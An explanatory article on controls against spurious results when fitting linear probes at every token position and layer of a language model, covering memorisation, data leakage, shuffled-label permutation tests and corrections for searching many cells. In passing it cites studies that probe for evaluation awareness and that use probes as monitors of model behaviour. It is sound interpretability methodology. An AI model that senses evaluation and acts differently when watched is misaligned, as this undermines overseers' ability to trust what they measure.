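# Controls for spurious results when fitting linear probes to language model activations at each token position

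## What it means to fit a probe at each token position

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. With language models, they often train hundreds of probes, one for each combination of token position and layer, and look for where the probes score well. This search can appear to find information that isn't there. To guard against this, researchers use controls such as held-out test data, shuffled labels, untrained networks and random directions.

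### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token's position is its place in the text, counted from the start or from a particular token such as a line break. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose tokenizer splits each word of a three-word Latin phrase into three tokens, so the phrase takes up nine token positions.

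The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at one position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Here, an activation is the value of this total at one layer ℓ and one position t, written h with the indices ℓ and t.

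Information moves between positions only through attention, the part of a layer that reads from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. In models that produce text from left to right, attention at a position can read only from that position and earlier ones. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the activation at "capital" is therefore the same whatever words follow it. Only the activation at "Hartford", the last position, can carry information from the whole sentence.

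### The probe and two ways of fitting it

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer, left the network itself untouched, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes a single number,

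score = w·h + b,

where w is a vector as long as the activation, w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation extends along it. A high score counts as a yes.

The probe can only take a weighted sum, so its success depends on the form of the information as well as on its presence. Alain and Bengio showed this with ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. A probe got 99 percent of the validation images wrong when fitted to the raw image, and 31 percent wrong when fitted to the last block of layers. The later layers can contain no information about the image that the raw pixels lack, so the probe improved because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum could use.

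Fitting the probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the more common method, turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to its true label. An example with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if its label is positive and 2.13 if it is negative, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the total loss stops falling. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

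The other way needs no optimiser. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of all positive examples, average those of all negative examples, and take the difference as the direction:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

They worked with true and false statements, and proposed the method because logistic regression can point somewhere other than the feature one is after. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, that the class averages differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, and that within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). A better classifier for these data uses the direction (1, −0.8), because the second number, though it has no bearing on the label by itself, shares most of its noise with the first, and subtracting it cancels some of that noise. Logistic regression heads for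 this second direction. So does a corrected version of the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark obtain by multiplying with the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, the table of how the numbers vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

This method is called linear discriminant analysis. It classifies more accurately, but it puts a large weight on the second number, which does not represent the property. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the simple difference classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's output.

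### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The usual metric for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is the formula *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses.

| Rank | Probe score | True label | Negatives ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
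| 1 | 2.1 | positive | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | positive | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | negative | |
| 4 | −0.2 | positive | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | negative | |

Three positives and two negatives make six pairs. The positive example scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. (A tie would count as half.) AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. This probe gets three of the five examples right with a threshold of 0 and four with a threshold of −1. In the two-number example above, if the noise is normally distributed, the plain difference of means has an AUROC of 0.76 and the corrected direction has 0.88.

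An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A value well below that still indicates a signal, because the probe is consistently ranking examples the wrong way round. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a probe on prompts that told the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements went against the instruction and counted as lies. The probe's AUROC was about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

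### One position or many

A text of 20 tokens has 20 activations at every layer, and a researcher has to decide which of them to train on. A per-position probe sees only the activations from one position, one vector per text. A pooled probe draws on many positions together. The most common form of pooling averages over the tokens, and because the probe is linear it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then applies w, or applies w to each token and averages the scores. The mean-pooled probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) has the second form:

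score = (1/n) Σₜ w·hₜ.

The order of combining tokens and applying the direction does matter for the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes the highest of the token scores, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, merge the activations into one vector before applying the direction. Another option is to treat each token as a separate training example, which multiplies the number of examples without adding new texts. Ying and colleagues compared this with training on the last token and on the average, and chose the average.

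Neither probing the last token nor averaging over tokens is better in every case. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a mean AUROC over 20 domains of 0.95 for probes on the last token, 0.85 for the average over all tokens, and 0.93 for the average over response tokens alone. In a comparison by the research group EleutherAI, averaging did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Later activations already contain context from earlier ones, but there is still a reason to pool. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that the model compresses and filters that context, so the whole sequence can hold signal that no single position retains.

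The two designs also test different things. A pooled probe can show that the property is readable somewhere in the text, but its single direction is a compromise between positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that the activations at each position have their own class averages and spread, so a direction estimated at one position would differ from a direction estimated at another. Researchers do sometimes apply a direction estimated at one position to others. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed differences of means from contrasting pairs, such as the same question with the answer "(A)" and with the answer "(B)", and then scored new prompts by averaging over all their tokens. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but it reveals little about where in the text the information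 is, which requires a separate probe at each position.

Per-position probes only make sense if "position 7" means the same thing in every text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on facts about people under invented names, one batch of people after another, then tested whether they could predict a name's batch from the model's activations. All the names had the same number of tokens and the test question followed one template, so every name began and ended at the same position. When texts vary, researchers define positions by a feature the texts share. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, number positions from the line break in a rhyming couplet, and Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, locate the tokens that state the actual answer, such as "Hartford", wherever they fall in the response.

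### The map of layers and positions

Fitting one probe for every pair of layer and position gives a grid of scores, which papers usually show as a heat map with positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each pair, like its square in the heat map, is called a cell.

Researchers search the whole grid because they don't know beforehand which tokens and layers hold the information. Many studies of truthfulness probe only the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this assumes the full stop in "Boston is in the US." holds all the information about whether the sentence is true, and that the model has moved it there intact from the words that determine the answer. By probing every cell instead, researchers hope to measure at which token the information appears, how many layers it takes to become readable, and whether it stays there or appears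 later somewhere else. The results also help them choose where to place a monitor, which works best at the cell with the clearest signal, and where to start an experiment that alters activations.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' map looks much as it should. It is dark until after the first tokens of the invented name, because nothing before the name distinguishes one batch from another. It is bright at the end of the name and at the last token of the question, especially in the upper half of the 16 layers, where probes told the first batch from the last with over 90 percent accuracy on names they had not been trained on.

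Orgad and colleagues fitted probes at each token position to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. In Mistral-7b-instruct, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the answer went on, peaked at the tokens that state the answer, and rose again to a lower peak towards the end. On the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset, a probe on the last generated token had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the exact answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.92.

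In other studies, probe scores vary less regularly across positions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict when a model would emit a particular marker. The best position was just before the model starts its reasoning, where the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, scores on two of the benchmarks fell to near chance. Yet on another benchmark, one probe reached 0.86 at a position early in the final response. That score could reflect how the model handles those questions, or it could be an accident, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

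In an imaginary study, a researcher uses a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, like Gaperon-8B. The researcher has 300 texts of exactly 20 tokens, half of them with some property and half without, and uses 200 for training and 100 for testing. The map has 32 × 20 = 640 cells, one for each layer and position. For each cell, the researcher fits a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers, 4,096 in w and one in b, to 200 activations. The cell for layer 18 at position 12 comes out much brighter than its neighbours, but this alone does not show that the model holds the property there.

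The probe may have memorised its 200 training examples, in which case a high score on them will not carry over to new texts. The cell's score may be high by chance, since the highest of 640 noisy scores will look good even if no cell contains anything. Something else at position 12 may predict the label, such as which word appears there. Or the information may be present but unused by the model. Ma and Rui caution about their own results that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded at that position, not that it drives what the model writes.

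## Why a probe can fit random labels, and what held-out data fixes

If activations have enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on its training examples, even random ones. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem gives the exact point at which this stops being possible.

### Cover's counting theorem

Take N points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative. There are 2^N ways of doing this. A labelling is separable if some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other. For a probe without the constant b, this means 100 percent accuracy on the training data. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the share of labellings that are separable as

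share = (1/2)^(N−1) · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] if N > d,

share = 1 if N ≤ d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The share equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent: none is a weighted sum of the others. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that allow both is the number of separable labellings of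 the old points in d − 1 dimensions. If S(N, d) is the number of separable labellings, then

S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1).

The count is always 2 in one dimension, so each new point adds 2 to the count in two dimensions. All 4 labellings of two points are separable, as are 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

That last case is an example of a general rule that exactly half of all labellings are separable when N = 2d, because 2d − 1 coin tosses are as likely to give fewer than d heads as d or more. In high dimensions, the separable share drops steeply around N = 2d. With d = 4,096, it is above 99.999 percent for 7,800 points and below 0.001 percent for 8,600. The constant b acts as one extra dimension, which changes these figures little.

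The imaginary study from the previous section has 200 training texts and activations of 4,096 numbers, so N is far below d. There are about 10^60 ways to label 200 texts, and a probe can fit every one of them without error, because when the 200 activations are linearly independent, there is a w that produces any given set of 200 scores. The researcher would therefore learn nothing from a training accuracy of 100 percent in all 640 cells.

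A common exception occurs when all the texts open with the same words. The activations at those positions are then identical, so they are not in general position, and any probe gives them the same score.

### Fewer examples at each position

A pooled probe that treats every token as a training example has many more points to fit than a per-position probe. With 600 training texts of 20 tokens, a per-position probe has 600 points in 4,096 dimensions and can fit any labels, while a pooled probe has 12,000 points, well above the threshold of 8,192. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit of pooling, because tokens from the same text resemble each other and share a label, so they constrain the probe less than 12,000 unrelated points would. Pooling also requires enough texts. The 200 texts in the imaginary study supply only 4,000 tokens, still fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. A probe fitted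 to the average over each text's tokens gains no examples.

When texts differ in length, later positions have even fewer examples. If 200 training texts range from 20 to 100 tokens, perhaps 30 reach position 90, and nearly all 30 may have the same label. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) had this problem with probes for successive steps of an AI agent's task. Where a step had too few training tasks, or only one class of label, the study used a probe fitted to data pooled across steps. The monitor can then still score that step, but the score doesn't show what a probe fitted to that step alone could find.

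### What an L2 penalty changes

Most researchers fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖², a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Without the penalty, the loss on separable data has no minimum and the weights would grow forever. Once a probe has every training example on the correct side, doubling w and b doubles every score and lowers the loss further, for example from 0.13 at a score of 2 to 0.02 at a score of 4. The penalty stops this growth. At a well-chosen strength, it also usually improves performance on new texts, because the probe relies less on directions in which the training examples differ only by chance.

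Regularisation does not stop the probe from fitting random labels. A weak penalty leaves the training examples separated and only shrinks the scores, which changes neither their order nor the AUROC. Under a very strong penalty, w points along the difference between the class means, and this direction can also fit random labels. Suppose each of the 200 activations consists of 4,096 independent noise values with a variance of 1, and half the texts get a positive label at random. Each text is included in the mean of its own class, which pushes its score towards the correct side by about 4,096/100 = 41. The other 199 texts add noise with a standard deviation of about 9. Because the push is about 4.5 times this standard deviation, the probe gets nearly all 200 training labels right. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which makes the difference-of-means probe worse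 at memorising labels, but its training score is still no evidence of a signal.

### Keeping related examples together

Scoring the probe on new texts prevents memorisation from inflating the score. If the labels are random, a probe that has memorised 200 of them has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on the other 100 texts. When examples are few, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. In both methods, the test texts must not influence the probe, but they can do so accidentally in several ways.

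The most damaging form of leakage is a test example closely related to one in the training data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a probe could identify which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version reported 84.5 percent accuracy, but its test data included rows derived from the training pairs. The corrected version, which keeps all rows from a pair in the same split, reports 61.5 percent.

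Leakage can also push a score below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on two versions of each question, one with a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge and one without the contradiction. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The test example then closely resembled a training example with the opposite label, and at layer 8 the probe was right only 24.4 percent of the time. Splitting by question raised this to 56 percent.

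Related examples in the training and test data are sometimes exact copies. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) included a control with two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty, the property under study. The probe should have performed at chance, but its AUROC was close to 1 because identical activation vectors appeared in both the training folds and the test fold. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed the leak. Per-position probing produces such duplicates whenever two texts share all their tokens up to the probed position.

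A grouped split fixes this by putting each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-out set. Depending on the data, a group may be a question with all its sampled answers, a chain of reasoning with all its steps, or a template with all its variants. In the study of tool errors, each group is one task, and all its records, across steps and experimental conditions, go into the same fold.

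Grouping doesn't always change the result much. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning, cut the text off after that step and had the model continue. They used probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. One question could yield up to 15 continuations, so they grouped the folds by question. Ungrouped folds changed the accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, grouped and ungrouped folds gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models, and the grouped figure was slightly higher for three.

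Cover's theorem may partly explain Jia and Mu's result. They joined the activations from three positions into one vector of 10,752 numbers, then reduced it to 128 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. With 2,000 examples and five folds, a linear probe trains on 1,600 points in 128 dimensions and has little capacity to memorise individual questions. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, detection was nearly perfect under both designs, so leakage could hardly have raised it. By contrast, Kirin's probe had over 2,000 inputs and only a faint signal to detect. Researchers seldom know in advance which situation applies, and grouping does little harm when it is unnecessary.

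### Fitting every step on the training data

Before fitting a probe, researchers usually standardise each of the 4,096 activation values by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute the means and standard deviations from all 300 texts, the test texts influence the probe's inputs. This leak is usually small because it involves no labels and each text contributes only 1/300 of the mean.

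A preparatory step that uses the labels can invalidate the test. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the activations are independent noise. A researcher keeps the 50 of the 4,096 activation numbers that correlate best with the labels across all 300 texts, then splits the data. Those 50 will have correlations of around 0.16 in magnitude by luck. Because the test texts were included when the numbers were selected, the correlations also appear in the test set, and a probe that adds up the 50 numbers with the appropriate signs has a test AUROC of about 0.95. Selecting the 50 on the training texts alone would give a test AUROC of about 0.5.

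The safe procedure is to treat every such step as part of the fitting and repeat it from scratch in each fold. The study of tool errors does this by combining standardisation and logistic regression in a single pipeline.

### Choosing the penalty, the layer and the position

The strength of the penalty must also be chosen without using the test labels. If a researcher tries ten strengths and reports the best test score, that score will be somewhat too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the strength with a second set of folds inside the training data. The researcher then refits the probe at that strength on all the training data and scores it on the outer fold. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated this procedure over 50 outer splits, each with 80 percent of the data for training, and found a mean AUROC of 0.881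 with a 95 percent interval of ±0.008. However, splits of the same dataset overlap heavily, so an interval computed across them understates the uncertainty about new problems.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict which requests these were from the activation at the last token of each prompt, and evaluated it with nested cross-validation. Memorisation was certain, because each activation had 8,192 numbers and each outer fold left only 80 requests for training. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 0.5 despite the uneven split. It was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer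 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

The fitted direction can depend heavily on the sample. In the same study, Jalal-Kamali fitted directions on each half of the requests and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two differences of means had a similarity of 0.82. Two directions fitted with ridge regression, which also uses an L2 penalty, had a similarity of only 0.29, although they separated the held-out requests about equally well. A good held-out score therefore supports the claim that the information is readable, but doesn't establish that the probe has found a unique direction for it.

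Choosing a layer and position is like choosing a penalty, but with many more options. If the researcher in the imaginary study reports the highest test score among the 640 cells, they have used the 100 test texts to choose the cell. One solution is to divide the 300 texts into 140 for fitting, 60 for choosing the cell, and 100 for testing the chosen cell once. Another is to choose the cell within the inner folds. Jalal-Kamali reported every layer he probed, and the peak of 0.866 is barely higher than the scores at the many layers around it, so picking the best layer can't have raised the score much.

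The texts used to choose a layer should also resemble those the probe will be used on. Yen's probes had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, which favours layer 20. But Yen wanted to apply them to claims that a model had extracted from biographies containing an altered year. In these claims, the model either copied the altered year or restored the true one. The AUROC on them was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

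### How far chance moves a held-out score

Even with all these precautions, a probe that has found nothing will rarely score exactly 0.5. If the scores have no relation to the labels, every ordering of n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples is equally likely, and the AUROC has a standard error of

SE = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂)).

For 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard error is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058. Roughly 95 percent of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, between 0.39 and 0.61.

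| Positive test texts | Negative test texts | Standard error | Upper end of the 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.149 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.097 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.54 |

The range of AUROCs that chance can produce depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, so it is much wider for 10 positives and 90 negatives than for 50 of each. At a late position that only 16 test texts reach, an AUROC of 0.75 is within that range. A heat map coloured only by AUROC shows this position in the same colour as one with an AUROC of 0.75 on 100 test texts, even though the result from 16 texts is much less reliable.

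The formula assumes independent examples. Counting the 20 tokens of each of 100 texts separately would give 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives and a standard error of 0.013, which is far too small because a probe tends to classify the tokens of one text all correctly or all incorrectly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) handles this with a bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data, and resamples whole questions instead of single answers. The effect of resampling by group varies. It was small in one of Yen's comparisons, because the 67 positive claims concerned 63 different people and so were nearly independent. The interval was 0.866 to 0.939 when Yen resampled by the person a biography described, and 0.863 to 0.940 when each claim was treated as independent.

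The formula also assumes one fixed probe and one test set. In cross-validation, the training sets overlap and the scores come from several probes, so the formula is only a rough guide. Jalal-Kamali instead reran the whole procedure on shuffled labels, 200 times for each layer. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the shuffled runs at every layer from 4 onward.

### Errors that the training and test data share

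Held-out data exposes patterns that exist only in the training examples, but a mistake that runs through the entire dataset carries over to the test set and looks like a real signal. Jia and Mu first labelled their continuations with a rule based on keywords, such as "wait" and "actually" for self-correction. Some of the altered reasoning steps contained these words, so the labels partly reflected how Jia and Mu had altered the step. Probes predicted these labels with 99.9 percent accuracy. After a language model relabelled the ambiguous cases, the same kind of probe reached 75.0 percent on the same activations. The 25-point drop is more than ten times the effect of grouping the folds. No way of splitting the data would have revealed the problem, because the same rule had labelled both the training and test data.

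The new labels were also flawed. A probe that predicted whether the model would ignore the error matched 79.4 percent of the language model's labels, in a sample where always guessing "ignore" would have matched about 67 percent. On 198 continuations with human labels, it matched 66.7 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for always guessing "ignore".

Even when the labels are correct, a probe can also detect something other than the property of interest. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. The probe predicted the large model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Requests that led to a clarifying question were more ambiguous, and the small model represented that ambiguity too. Probes on the larger model scored about 14 points higher, though Jalal-Kamali notes that part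 of this margin may come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail.

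## Shuffled labels and the search over many positions

Brain imaging researchers searched large grids of noisy measurements long before anyone probed a language model. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and the usual analysis tests each voxel for a response to what the subject is doing. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009). The analysis found active voxels in the salmon's brain, but none remained after a correction for the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues point out that at least one false positive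 among 130,000 voxels is almost certain, and that investigators often ignored the correction.

In the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which means selecting part of a dataset and then testing it on the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of a study in which neurons show no overall change after a manipulation. When the researchers split the neurons by their activity beforehand, the quiet ones appear to become more active and the active ones quieter. This can happen even if the manipulation does nothing. Some neurons are in the quiet group only because they happened to give a low reading, and their next reading will tend to be higher. For the same reason, if a researcher picks a heat map cell for its high score, the score will tend to drop on new texts.

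Researchers can easily do this without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary statistics for months, until they lose track of which came first. According to *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020), choosing a time window after seeing the recordings also has benefits, because it lets researchers adapt to differences between experiments and discover effects outside the windows that earlier work would suggest. But it also risks many more false positives. Choosing a token position after seeing the heat map involves the same trade-off. A permutation test lets the researcher search the whole map and still find out how often chance would produce an equally good result.

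### The permutation test

The test compares the real score with scores from data in which the labels are random:

1. Fit and score the probe with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among examples that could have had each other's labels if the activations carried no signal.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including any choice of inputs, penalty, layer or position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and let b be the number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one.
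5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real run as one of the possible shuffles. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real run is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 runs. With 200 shuffles, of which three match or beat the real score, p is 4/201, or about 0.02. If none do, p takes its smallest possible value, 1/201, or about 0.005.

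How to shuffle the labels in step 2 depends on how the data were produced. If all tokens of a text share a label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole texts. Shuffling them token by token would treat the tokens as independent and keep the null scores too close to 0.5. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found errors of this kind in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected them in another 36 percent. If every question comes with one correct and one wrong answer, the researcher swaps the two labels at random for each question, with probability one half. If a model makes several attempts at each programming problem, the researcher should shuffle labels only among attempts at the same problem, so that hard problems keep their low success rates.

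Skipping part of step 3 can make the test useless. In the previous section, using the test labels to pick 50 activation numbers gave an AUROC of about 0.95 on pure noise. If the researcher shuffled the labels only after picking the numbers, the null scores would centre on 0.5, and the 0.95 would look like strong evidence of a real signal. If the researcher picked 50 new numbers after each shuffle, the null scores would also be about 0.95, so the original score would not stand out.

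When a single test set wasn't used to fit the probes, the researcher can safely shuffle only the test labels and recompute the scores without refitting the probes, because the probes don't depend on those labels. This shortcut fails for cross-validation, where each example's label also helps to fit the probes for the other folds.

### Searching 640 cells

If no activation contained any information about the label, testing the 640 cells of the imaginary study at the 5 percent level would still produce 32 false positives on average. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, the standard error is 0.058, so the one-sided cutoff is an AUROC of 0.595. If the cells were independent, the best of them would score about 3.1 standard errors above chance on average, which is an AUROC of 0.68.

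The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 640 cells, a cell counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/640, or about 0.000078. The smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles is about 0.005, which is 64 times too large. Two hundred shuffles would be enough for a map of ten cells, but a map of 640 requires 12,799 shuffles and over 8 million probe fits.

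To correct for the search over all 640 cells of the map, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every cell in each shuffle and keeps only the highest AUROC. After 200 shuffles there are 200 maxima. A cell's corrected p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of maxima at least as high as that cell's score. Suppose the cell at layer 18 and position 12 has an AUROC of 0.74, and three of the 200 maxima are at least that high. Its corrected p-value is about 0.02. If the activations are unrelated to the labels in every cell, there is at most a 5 percent chance that any cell gets a corrected p-value of 0.05 or less.

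Using the maximum corrects the p-value but not the score of 0.74. The researcher still has to check that score on texts that weren't used to choose the cell.

When texts differ in length, few reach the late positions, so chance scores vary more there. A few such positions can produce most of the maxima and raise the significance threshold for every other cell, including those with 100 test texts. The researcher can prevent this by dividing each cell's distance from 0.5 by its standard error before taking the maximum.

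### Why neighbouring cells matter

The cells of a real map are far from independent. They all use the same texts and labels, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so activations at adjacent layers, such as 17 and 18, share most of their content. Attention also copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Probes in neighbouring cells therefore tend to get the same texts wrong, and the 640 cells provide fewer than 640 independent chances for a probe to score well by luck.

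The table shows the size of this effect for a test set of 50 positive and 50 negative texts, assuming the map is equivalent to a smaller number of independent cells.

| Equivalent number of independent cells | Average of the highest null AUROC | AUROC that the highest null cell beats 5 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.649 |
| 40 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| 640 | 0.680 | 0.719 |

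Nobody knows the equivalent number for a given map in advance. The Bonferroni threshold is always set for the worst case and requires about 0.72, which is why *MEG and EEG data analysis with MNE-Python* describes the correction as generally too conservative for correlated recordings. Using the maximum accounts for the correlations automatically, because each shuffle changes the labels and not the activations, so the null maps have the same correlations between cells as the real map.

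Correlation between cells doesn't change the average of 32 false positives, but it makes them cluster. One noise dataset may have none, while another may have a patch of 150. A smooth patch on a heat map is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because when a probe at layer 18 scores well by chance, the probes at layers 17 and 19 usually do too.

In 2007, Maris and Oostenveld proposed a permutation test for brain recordings that accounts for the size of such patches. As *Combining EEG and eye tracking* explains, 20 significant measurements in a row are more likely to reflect a real difference than 20 scattered ones. On a probe map, the cluster test first computes how many standard errors each AUROC is above 0.5 and drops every cell below a threshold, such as 1.645. It groups the remaining cells that touch into clusters, adds up the values in each cluster, and takes the largest sum. It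 repeats this for every shuffle and compares the real sum with the shuffled ones.

Comparing cluster sums can detect weak signals that cover many cells. A single cell at 0.68 has a sum of 3.1, while a cluster of 12 cells at 0.62 has a sum of about 25. Neither would pass a threshold of 0.70 for the maximum, but the 12-cell cluster might well exceed the largest cluster in nearly every shuffle, depending on how large the clusters in the shuffled maps are.

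The cluster test gains this sensitivity by being less precise about location. *The Temporal and Spatial Dynamics of Cortical Emotion Processing in Different Brain* notes that the test makes no inference about a specific time point at a specific sensor. For a probe map, a significant cluster from position 9 to position 14 is evidence that the whole map is not noise, but it does not establish that the information first appears at position 9, or that position 12 contains it. A claim about a particular token requires a test based on the maximum, or new data. The cluster test is also more sensitive to broad signals, so it may miss information concentrated in one token, such as the last token of a name.

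### How researchers choose layers and positions

Shuffled labels are a fair comparison only if the researcher searches the shuffled results the same way as the real ones. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four language models whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. They rewrote 500 questions in four styles, trained probes on the textbook-style versions, and tested them on all four. When they shuffled the training labels, the AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.488, and they conclude that the real probes detect correctness.

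Their main results, however, use the best layer for each model and style, which they chose on the test set, rather than an average over layers. With shuffled labels, the best-layer scores average 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style, compared with 0.488 when averaged over layers. The highest is 0.622, for Gemma-3-4B on questions in the style of a patient.

The real probes are well above this in most cases, but not on questions written as clinical notes.

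| Model | Best layer on clinical notes, real labels | Best layer on clinical notes, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.607 | 0.546 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.613 | 0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.681 | 0.612 |

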